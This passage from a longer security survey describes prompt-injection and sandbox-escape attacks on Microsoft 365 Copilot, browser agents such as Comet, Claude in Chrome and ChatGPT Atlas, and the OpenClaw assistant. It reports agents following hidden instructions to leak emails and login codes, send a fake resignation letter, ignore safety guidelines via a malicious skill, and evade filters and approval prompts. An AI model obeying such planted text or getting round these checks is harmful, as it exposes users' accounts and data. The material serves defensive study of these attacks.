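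ChatMate, another attack on the business product, began with a document. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that Copilot writes small programs to do calculations or build charts and runs them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no internet access. Hidden text in the document made Copilot run the attacker's code there. A safety layer was meant to refuse suspicious code, but its checks relied on the code's apparent purpose, and Rubrik's researchers made theirs look like a routine task. They then escaped from the sandbox to the machine that hosted it. Knight's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026) reported that a single Word document was enough to break out into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

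The attacker could then question the victim's Copilot, reading each full answer before choosing the next question. Earlier attackers mostly had to specify in advance what to take. Rubrik Zero Labs acknowledges that Reprompt had a closely related control loop, and says only the human-operated channel that returns complete answers is new. The flaw is CVE-2026-32193, with a severity score of 8.8.

ChatMate took far more skill than writing a clever email. The researcher found much of the sandbox well protected, could not reach other users' sessions and set the project aside for about a month before finding the way out. The work became much easier when the researcher discovered that Microsoft had built the sandbox on a cloud service that anyone can rent. This meant the researcher could study an identical copy without going through Copilot, and that the flaws extended beyond Copilot.

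CoSnitch followed in late August. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-24301, with a score of 8.8, and describes it as combining automatic prompt execution, data theft and lasting memory poisoning. The earlier Copilot attacks lacked this persistence. The notice calls the product "Microsoft Copilot" without the "365", which suggests the consumer version, though people use the shorter name for both.

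### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers were the team behind EchoLeak, who now worked as Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Each attack began with an email that the victim never had to open. When the employee later asked an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its hidden instructions. Microsoft's injection filters did not block any of the three attacks, which differed in how they sent the data out.

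Copilot put confidential information into an image's address. The browser then loaded the image through Bing, which passed the data to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email") that SearchLeak had used a similar route but needed at least one click. This flaw is CVE-2026-124115.

**Generated files.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. The attack made it save one with a link that contained confidential data. Microsoft's servers process such files in the background, which caused them to request the link. In Cato's tests, this sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. This flaw is CVE-2026-124132.

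The researchers got around the network restrictions on Copilot's code sandbox, and code that Copilot ran there sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. Microsoft rated this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, critical. Its score is 8.6, raised from 7.4.

The route through generated files is the most troubling of the three for a company that wants to detect theft. The image attack starts with a request from the employee's browser, where a content security policy applies and monitoring software might notice it. With generated files, the request comes from Microsoft's servers, possibly after the employee has closed the chat. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, worked similarly. A hidden instruction in a Gmail message made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send inbox data from OpenAI's servers to an attacker. *Compositional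 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that such a theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the company's devices.

Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reported that Microsoft patched the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers. Two of the three CVE entries, presumably those for the image and file flaws, were still marked "reserved" when Faisal wrote, meaning their full records had not appeared. Antipov could not confirm public scores for these two flaws.

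Cato said it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer, gives the same account. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a security company sees only part of what happens on Microsoft's servers and could easily miss an attack that runs there.

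Cato's researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. Microsoft can use the same method to find leaks before release, and criminals can use it too. Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents, offer the same code tool and may have related flaws, though nobody has confirmed that the ReLeak flaws affected them.

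### Has Microsoft made too little progress?

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products for securing AI, so it has a commercial interest in a harsh judgment. The table lists the main attacks, what the victim had to do in each, and how the data left.

| Disclosure | User action needed | Exit used | CVE number and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible data in a link (found February 2024) | Use Copilot, then click a link in its reply | Link | Fixed July 2024 |
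| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Use Copilot | Picture, through Teams | CVE-2025-32711, fixed May 2025 |
| Reprompt (January 2026, consumer product) | Click a Microsoft link | Copilot's own web access | Fixed January 2026 |
| Copilot Cowork leak (May 2026) | Open a message from the agent | Picture in an email | — |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Click a Microsoft link | Picture, through Bing | CVE-2026-42824, fixed by June 2026 |
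| ChatMate (July 2026) | Ask Copilot about a document | Code that escaped the sandbox | CVE-2026-32193 |
| ReLeak, images (December 2026) | Use Copilot | Picture, through Bing | CVE-2026-124115, fixed 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files (December 2026) | Use Copilot | Link in a saved file | CVE-2026-124132, fixed 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (December 2026) | Use Copilot | Code in the sandbox | CVE-2026-78501, fixed 17 September 2026 |

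Microsoft's record on patching is fairly good. It fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three ReLeak flaws before the researchers published them, without customers having to do anything, and nobody has reported a real theft through any of them. It also seems to have become faster. The 2024 flaw and Reprompt each took about five months to fix, and EchoLeak about four. Microsoft fixed the ReLeak sandbox flaw in four to seven weeks and the other two in 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in the reporting period Cato reported each one. These are only a few cases, and some flaws are harder to fix than others.

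Microsoft also publishes CVE numbers for flaws it has already repaired on its own servers, which lets outsiders follow the history. It has done so for at least ten flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. Some do not involve fooling a model. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) describes an important function that did not check who was using it, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50517* (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in attacker run code, with a score of 9.9. Both scores are higher than those of EchoLeak and its successors, and Microsoft could repair both flaws in the conventional way.

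However, the records often explain very little. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26129* (2026), from the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describe Copilot flaws published on 7 May, each with a score of 7.5. Each entry states in one sentence that Copilot failed to neutralise special elements and that an outsider could obtain information. A customer could not tell from this whether the leak involved an email, a link or something else, or what to look for in old logs. The count of ten is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect more searching by researchers as well as more flaws.

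Cato has a stronger case on preventing the next attack. EchoLeak got data past the content security policy through a Microsoft service that fetched any address on request. A year later SearchLeak did the same through a different Microsoft service, and ReLeak then used that service again. This may be because SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses, so repairing any one would have stopped it but left the others available to anyone who found a new way to start. This is only a possibility, since Microsoft has not said which repairs it made and Cato may have found a different path through Bing. Either way, Microsoft had strong reasons after EchoLeak to check every permitted domain for services that fetch outside addresses. Taler advises customers' security teams to do the same.

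Microsoft's publications support the criticism. In 2025, the company named pictures and links among the ways an assistant can leak data, yet both methods still worked in 2026. Microsoft promised in its documentation that the sandbox would have no network traffic, but two research teams got data out of it within the same year. Such a written guarantee can do harm because a company may rely on it and let Copilot handle more sensitive files.

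Whether the injection filters have improved is harder to judge. Each disclosure proves that at least one hostile email got through, but Microsoft might be stopping a much larger share of them than in 2025. To find out, someone would need to send a large and varied set of attacks at regular intervals and publish how many succeeded. An attacker who can send thousands of emails can succeed even if the filters stop most of them, so better filtering matters less than whether a successful injection can get data out.

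Cato is largely right on that measure. In early 2024 a victim had to click a link before any data left, but in the summer of 2026 attackers had three separate ways to take it without a click. Copilot had gained abilities in the meantime, and data could now leave through files and code as well as pictures. Microsoft blocked each route after it was reported, but it had released those abilities before they could withstand a hostile email.

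Reddy and Gujral suggest a more basic change. Copilot would leave outside emails out of its answers about internal matters unless the user asked for them. This would have stopped EchoLeak, however Aim Labs had worded its email. But many work questions involve both internal information and outside emails, such as whether a supplier's latest offer fits the project's budget. For those, the employee would have to let Copilot use outside emails again.

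## Assistants in the web browser: Comet, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas

An assistant in a web browser can open any site its user is logged in to, including email and forgotten shopping accounts, whereas Copilot can search whatever a company has indexed. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with a built-in assistant. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, is an *extension*, a small program that adds functions to an existing browser.

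### Why the barrier between websites no longer holds

Someone who is logged in to Gmail can normally open a malicious web page without exposing their mail. A script on that page can make the browser send Gmail a request, but the browser's *same-origin policy* prevents the script from reading the response. Under this policy, a script from one origin cannot read data from another unless the other site allows it. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (such as https), domain name and port number.

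The policy restricts scripts but not the user, who can read an address in an email and type it into a map. A browser assistant can likewise read any page and act on any site as the user. Everything it reads goes into one model, so text from one site can affect what it does on another. If a stranger's comment causes it to open the user's mailbox, the browser treats this as a logged-in user opening Gmail.

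Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues that the same-origin policy assumes a human decides what passes between sites. Vendors cannot simply stop assistants from moving information between sites, because people use them for that purpose, for example to add the ingredients in a recipe to a supermarket's shopping basket.

### Comet and Fellou

Brave, which makes a web browser, was building its own browsing agent in July 2025 when it examined Comet, a competitor. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib) describes the attack that Brave demonstrated. A user opened a Reddit discussion and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. Comet gave its model part of the page without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the comment's instructions.

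After the user asked for the summary, Comet carried out the attack without any further action from the user. It first opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then requested a one-time login code through a variant of Perplexity's web address where the user was not logged in. The code arrived in Gmail, which was open in the same browser, and Comet read it there. It then posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

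The attacker needed no server or website. Filters on pictures and links, which Microsoft relied on in Copilot, would not have helped, because the data left in an ordinary public post.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw had been fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

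In October, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet would also follow instructions that people could barely see. They placed the instructions in an image on a web page, in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, the software extracted the text and passed it to the model with the question. According to Willison, Comet then looked up the user's email address on the Perplexity account page and opened an external URL with the email address added to it.

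Fellou, another browser with an assistant, resisted hidden instructions to some extent but followed visible ones. The user only had to tell Fellou to go to the attacker's page, without asking for a summary, because the browser sent the page's text to the model on arrival. Fellou then opened Gmail, read the title of a recent email and loaded an outside web address that contained the title. As with SearchLeak, an email's title alone can expose a login code.

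Brave had told Fellou's makers about this on 20 August and Perplexity about the screenshots on 1 October. It published both attacks on 21 October without saying whether either company had fixed its product.

Later research found the same weakness across the industry. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity presented attacks on Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. Borah reports that a request to summarise an inbox led Claude to leak Gmail data, share the victim's Google Drive, and give the attacker control of the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. An earlier, related attack used a calendar invitation to make Comet steal files and take over a 1Password password vault. Perplexity has fixed that flaw, according to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*.

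Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, calls these weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and says the vendors' main protection is training the model to behave safely. Calling them design choices is persuasive, since the attacks use abilities that the vendors intended to provide. The claim about training is too broad, because Google at least has built restrictions outside the model.

### The forged click in Claude in Chrome

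The attacks on Comet and Fellou misled a language model. In July 2026, Manifold Security described a flaw in Claude in Chrome that an attacker could exploit by misleading only the conventional code around the model.

The flaw remained after an incomplete repair. In spring 2026 the security company LayerX had disclosed ClaudeBleed, which let other browser extensions give Claude any instruction. Claude in Chrome accepted messages from scripts running on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site, without checking who had put the scripts there. In May, Anthropic limited these scripts to requesting nine fixed tasks. Three were practice exercises for new users, three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

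The Hacker News (2026) explains how another extension could still start these tasks. Claude in Chrome waited for a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension never checked the mark. Any other extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore add the button to the page and fake a click on it, which Manifold did in six lines of code.

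In the default mode, then called "Ask before acting", an approval box still appeared before Claude read anything. Users who had chosen "Act without asking" had removed this last check, so the task ran silently. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

LayerX called ClaudeBleed a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its authority for the wrong caller. That term describes the forged click better than indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classified the attack. Anthropic, not the attacker, had written all nine prompts, so the model had no reason to reject them. The attack worked with the Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, and even a model that resisted every injection would have run the task. The distinction matters for the remedy, because Manifold says one added line of code would reject fake clicks.

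An attack required the victim to have already installed a malicious or compromised extension. An extension with access to every site could read Gmail without Claude, so the flaw mattered most for extensions that could access claude.ai but not Gmail. Manifold showed that it could start the tasks, but an attacker would still have needed a way to retrieve the results.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked that internal report as resolved before 9 June. Yet The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July, eight versions after the one Manifold first tested, and confirmed that the relevant code was unchanged. By 14 July there was still no patch, CVE number or public advisory.

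Manifold also found that the side panel, where users talk to Claude, could start with all permission checks off if its internal address contained a certain setting. A red warning appeared only after the session began. Anthropic closed this report too, arguing that only its own extension could create such an address, for tasks the user had already agreed to run unattended. That is a fair reason to treat the problem as less urgent, but if a later bug let another program create the address, the forged click would be much more dangerous.

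Anthropic has since moved the side panel on several paid plans to Cowork, its agent for everyday computer work. Anthropic's help pages from late November do not mention the forged click, so it is unclear whether the change fixed the flaw.

Other research suggests that browser assistants need better protection from other software in the browser. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) describes BragJack, an attack in which one malicious extension took over assistants in five products, including Comet and Claude in Chrome. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) explains that the extension redirected web traffic so that it could give the assistant its own complete instructions. In one demonstration, the assistant summarised the user's emails and sent them out. Google and Microsoft have patched their browsers, and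 the other vendors paid the researcher bounties.

### How OpenAI hardened Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, two months after Brave's first report on Comet. Fortune (2025) described two of its protections at launch. In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's accounts. Watch Mode is meant to keep users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations. Logged-out mode is the stronger protection because it keeps most private data out of an attacker's reach, but it doesn't work for tasks such as answering email.

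OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described how the company searched for attacks before criminals found them. It trained a language model to act as the attacker. This model writes a hostile text and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the Atlas agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses the record to revise the text, often several times, before producing a final version. Like Zhang and colleagues in their work on false memories, OpenAI trained its attacker with reinforcement learning. It chose this method because a realistic attack may take tens or hundreds of steps, with no sign of success until the end.

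One attack that this system found began with an email in the user's inbox that contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks and gave all Atlas users the improved model. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the model's safety instructions. OpenAI's testers have an advantage over outsiders because they can see the agent's private reasoning. The system found attack strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

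However, OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer it made Atlas. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet. Zenity's August demonstration against Atlas started with a link under a popular post on X. The agent opened WhatsApp Web and sent the same message to all the user's contacts. *Los navegadores con IA no son más seguros que Internet Explorer* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that Zenity's researchers found more controls in OpenAI's product than in its competitors' but still bypassed them.

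*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Atlas would close on 9 August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it no longer receives updates. OpenAI moved Atlas's abilities to the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files. The app can also use a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI offers an extension for Chrome. These products present the same basic problem, but results from Atlas may not apply to them.

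### How Google and Anthropic protect their agents

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's approach, which partly rebuilds the barrier between sites. For each task, a gating function that never sees web content decides which origins are relevant. The agent may read all of these origins but may click and type on only some of them. Chrome also stops the agent from opening an address written by the model unless the address is already public, a rule similar to OpenAI's.

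A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so hostile text on the page cannot reach it directly. Another model scans each page for injections.

This design should stop an attack like the one on Comet, because a request to summarise a Reddit page gives no reason to open Gmail. It would help less if the user had asked for something that needed both sites. The main safeguard would then be to let the agent read Reddit without posting there, but Google's first version kept a single list of sites, and the agent could both read and act on all of them. Zenity's attacks in August 2026 included Gemini in Chrome, so the protections as built had gaps. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach them.

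Anthropic relies more on models that check other models' work. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, one classifier screens incoming content and another checks each action before it runs. Claude must ask before opening financial sites and cannot open some other kinds of site. Organisations can limit it to sites on an allow-list. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, which protects those accounts even if every classifier fails.

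Of the three companies, only Anthropic has published a recent success rate for attacks on its browser agent. In internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8, less than 0.08% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic had reported a fall from 23.6% to 11.2% in 2025, but the tests may differ too much for a direct comparison. The latest tests combined known attack techniques, and Anthropic warns that new ones may succeed. Even if a rate of 0.08% held in real use, a criminal who reached 100,000 users could expect about 80 successes. When Anthropic first announced the extension, Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, expected the whole idea to prove "fatally flawed". The improvement since then is substantial, but a low average rate is not very reassuring when one success can expose several accounts, as Zenity's attack on Claude showed.

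By December 2026, Claude in Chrome was still in beta in the browser itself. Researchers were still targeting Comet, as BragJack showed in September. Amazon had also sued Perplexity over Comet's activity on Amazon's shopping site.

### What confirmation prompts can and cannot stop

All these vendors' products ask the user to confirm some actions. Chrome asks before it visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, sends a message or completes a purchase. OpenAI designed Atlas to ask before sending an email or buying something, but OpenAI didn't say in its account of the resignation letter whether Atlas had asked.

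A confirmation prompt works best when it shows the user something obviously wrong. If Comet had asked before posting on Reddit, a user who wanted only a summary would have seen their own email address and login code in the draft. A request to open Gmail would have been easier to approve without thinking, especially for someone who often let the assistant read mail. Confirmation is therefore most useful just before the assistant sends data, and the prompt should show the exact text and recipient. It gives less protection when the data is hidden in a long web address or when merely opening a page sends the data out.

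As with approvals for new memories, people may stop reading prompts that appear too often. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks*, which summarises research by Zenity, raises this concern about Claude in Chrome. Borah adds that people who see too many requests may turn them off. Both concerns are plausible, but neither source measures how often either happens, and Borah works for a company that sells security for agents.

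Approving a whole plan reduces interruptions, but the user has to judge the plan before the assistant has read the pages that might mislead it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says Claude will not depart from an approved plan without asking, but Borah describes a test in which it visited a site outside the plan. Borah also reports that the ClaudeBleed researchers bypassed the approval step with software that repeatedly sent approvals and changed what the agent saw on the page. A confirmation is reliable only if other software cannot answer it or change what it describes.

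Anthropic now offers three settings, including "Manually approve", which replaces "Ask before acting", and "Skip all approvals", which replaces "Act without asking". Anthropic says that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in "Skip all approvals" mode. According to the guide, Claude still needs permission in every mode to enter sensitive information or grant authorisations. Without an automatic check, that rule presumably depends on the model following it, which prompt injection attacks try to prevent.

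The third setting, "Automatically approve", is the default in the Cowork side panel. Claude reviews each action, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes prompts the user. If it keeps blocking actions, it goes back to requesting approval for every step. For routine work, this is probably safer than having the user approve everything, because people get tired and review later requests less carefully. But an attacker may be able to fool both the agent and the automatic check. Anthropic still advises users to supervise Claude closely, or switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

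## OpenClaw: an assistant with control of a whole computer

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and usually talk to through a messaging app. It can control a browser, read and write local files, run programs and give commands to the operating system, even when nobody is at the keyboard. No company runs it centrally, so each owner has to configure it, update it and decide who can reach it. In early 2026, many owners made mistakes in doing so.

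### How the parts work together

The main part of OpenClaw is the *gateway*, a program that runs all the time and connects the owner's messaging apps, the language model and the tools. It checks who may connect and which tools an agent may use. Owners manage it from a control page in their web browser. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on (*localhost*).

Suppose Dana is out and texts the assistant for last year's allotment bill. WhatsApp delivers the text to the gateway, which passes it to the model along with what the assistant has stored about Dana. The model outputs a request to search the documents folder, and the gateway runs the search on the command line. The model processes the result, perhaps requests another command, and writes a reply that arrives on Dana's phone.

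The model usually runs on the servers of a provider the owner chooses, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, rather than on Dana's computer. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* points out that this provider receives every request and all the data the agent processes. OpenClaw also works with models that run locally.

OpenClaw keeps its settings, credentials, memory and skills in files on the owner's computer. The memory consists of Markdown notes, which can be read in any text editor. All Things Open explains that users can write skills themselves, ask the agent to write them, or download them from ClawHub, the project's public registry. Because the agent can edit its own settings, memory and skills, an attacker who briefly controls it may change its behavior for months.

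### From Clawdbot to a foundation

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched the assistant as Clawdbot in November 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, though Kaspersky gives December. In late January 2026, over 20,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave it a star, similar to a bookmark, in one day. Anthropic objected to the name's similarity to Claude, and Steinberger changed it to Moltbot. The assistant became OpenClaw a few days later, on 30 January, according to the project's code history (Willison, 2026).

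Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes his wish to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which would need more thought about safety. Fortune (2026) reported that critics asked whether the project had sold out. OpenAI did not take ownership. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit with paid staff, now maintains the software and keeps it under an open licence. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan. But OpenAI has a good deal of influence over the project, because it is also a major donor, provides free use of its models and employs Steinberger, who still makes the main technical decisions.

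OpenClaw's number of users is hard to determine. The Foundation claims 4.5 million new "claws" a week but doesn't define a claw, and one person can create several. The project is clearly active, though. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reported that 933 people contributed to version 2.0, released on 30 August. Another release followed in October, and by late November the Foundation was trying to attract large businesses, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

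### One trusted person per agent

OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, part of the project's documentation, assumes that all users of a gateway trust one another. Anyone who can message an agent shares its access to tools. If Dana adds the assistant to a family group chat, a cousin may be able to ask for Dana's files just as Dana can. People can also leak data by accident. Kaspersky describes a user who told the assistant to list everything in the home directory, and it posted the list to a group chat.

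The documentation advises owners to decide first who can talk to the assistant and then where it can act, and to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model. This is the right order because injected text has often manipulated the models in other assistants. The default settings are less cautious, letting the agent on a gateway with one trusted owner run commands on the computer without asking for approval. The project calls this an intentional choice.

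The project also doesn't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a login check, a policy or a sandbox. Matvey Kukuy, who heads the company Archestra.AI, emailed a prompt injection to an inbox linked to OpenClaw, then asked the assistant to check the mail. It handed over a private key from the computer. Under the project's rules, a report of such an attack could be closed without action. This is defensible because the maintainers have no patch that stops the assistant from following injected instructions, but it makes a falling vulnerability count a poor measure of how likely an owner is to lose data.

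### CVE-2026-25253: stealing the gateway's token with one link

The most serious early flaw let an attacker steal the owner's access token by getting the owner to open one link, without having to manipulate a model. The gateway recognises its owner by this token, which the control page keeps in the owner's browser. In January 2026 the security company depthfirst found that a link to the control page could specify a different gateway. The page saved the new address, connected to it immediately and sent it the token. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) notes that each step looked safe in isolation.

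On most installations the attacker could not have used the stolen token directly, because the gateway listens only on localhost and doesn't accept connections from other computers. But the owner's browser runs on the same computer as the gateway, so the researcher at depthfirst built a web page whose script made the browser connect to the gateway and send the token.

The browser's same-origin policy did not prevent this because it does not cover *WebSockets*, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The receiving server has to check which site started the connection, and OpenClaw's gateway didn't.

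The token carried administrator rights. The researcher used it to turn off the owner's approval prompts for dangerous commands, then made the agent run commands on the computer itself instead of in the sandbox. An attacker could then run any command. The sequence took milliseconds once the victim had opened the page, and the victim didn't have to type or approve anything.

OpenClaw's developers had built the prompts and the sandbox to contain a misbehaving agent. These protections were useless against someone with the token, because the token included permission to switch them off. Any assistant that lets one credential both use the agent and change its safety settings would have the same weakness.

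OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, before depthfirst published its account on 1 February. The control page now requires confirmation before it connects to a new gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and lists all earlier versions as affected. depthfirst told owners to replace any token that might have leaked, since a thief could otherwise keep using a copy after the update.

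The public record shows a working attack but no known victims. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes a 3 February entry by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists only a proof of concept.

The researcher had to disable approval prompts, among other protections. In February, depthfirst described these prompts as on by default, but according to the project's later documentation, they are off by default for a single owner.

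### Gateways open to the internet

Some owners made attacks easier by exposing the gateway to the open internet. The project recommends encrypted tunnels for remote access, but a direct connection is more convenient.

Kaspersky explains how an owner could also do this by mistake. The gateway accepted any connection from its own computer without a login. Many people put such a program behind a *reverse proxy*, a server that receives outside traffic and passes it on. If the owner had set up the proxy badly, every visitor's request seemed to come from the gateway's own computer, so the gateway gave strangers full access.

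In late January, a researcher using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found nearly a thousand installations that required no login. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, gained access to Anthropic keys, Slack accounts and months of chat history, and could send messages as the owner and run commands as an administrator.

Several companies then counted the gateways visible from outside. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked their growth over the last week of January. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* explains that Censys searched for web pages with the project's earlier names in their titles, a method that could miss pages already renamed OpenClaw. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted every gateway that Bitsight had observed over 13 days, including any that went offline during that time.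 SecurityScorecard updated its live dashboard every 15 minutes, so reporters got different figures depending on when they looked.

| Date in 2026 | Instances reported | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz, for Bitsight |
| February, lower reading | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard |
| February, higher reading | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard |
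| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys |

The lower February count comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, which noted that the number was still rising. Those instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, so a scan that counts addresses gives a smaller total than one that counts installations. The higher count comes from an article in The Register, reposted on Disroot as *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

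longform.social treats the change from 135,000 to 63,070 as a fall of about 53% in six weeks. This is doubtful because it compares two companies' scans. Censys' own count nearly tripled between the end of January and the end of March. Even that comparison is rough, because by March Censys was identifying the software in a different way, from how it responded.

Etay Maor of Cato Networks also searched Censys data, live during an interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference, and got a much larger number, almost 500,000, according to Claw Times's summary of a VentureBeat article. A broad search can pick up unrelated software or count one machine several times, which probably explains much of the gap. There is strong evidence for tens of thousands of exposed gateways, but not for hundreds of thousands.

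These figures cover exposed and vulnerable gateways, not break-ins. A gateway is exposed if a stranger can contact it, though most of those in the January scan still required a token. A gateway is vulnerable if it runs software with a known flaw. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported that 12,812 instances in SecurityScorecard's data had flaws that could let an attacker run commands. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, but 12,812 is 32% of 40,214, so the two figures must measure different things.

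A compromised gateway is one that an attacker has entered. The closest figure is 549, the number of instances that SecurityScorecard linked to earlier breaches. These links do not show that anyone got in through OpenClaw, since the same address or organisation may have suffered an unrelated breach.

Scans also miss gateways that are private but still unsafe. The one-link attack worked on computers that none of these counts would have included. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, since version 2.0, the installer has refused network set-ups that would expose OpenClaw without a login. This should prevent the worst mistake in new installations, but not in every old one.

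### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A well-configured gateway does not protect an owner who installs data-stealing software on it. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. Koi Security began checking the registry in late January and announced on 1 February that it had found a coordinated campaign it named ClawHavoc.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. They presented the skills as trading bots, financial assistants and other useful tools. Many came with installation instructions that included running AuthTool, a supposedly necessary program that was actually malware. It stole browser passwords, keys for AI services and cryptocurrency wallets, among other things. Because the attackers tricked users into running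 the malware themselves, they did not need to fool the model.

A skill can also contain malicious instructions for the agent. Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco tested one called "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had pushed to the top of the rankings. OpenClaw followed the skill's instructions to ignore its safety guidelines and send data to the skill author's server with a command that showed the user nothing. Such a skill may consist mostly of ordinary English, which makes it harder for malicious-code scanners to detect.

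*ClawdPwned*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, audited 2,556 public skills against the security organisation OWASP's list of ten major risks in language-model applications and identified 49 as probably malicious. One collected full credit card details and made purchases by itself. Another posed as a job-application helper and took LinkedIn passwords and the secrets used to generate two-factor login codes. A third planted an attacker's text in the agent's memory.

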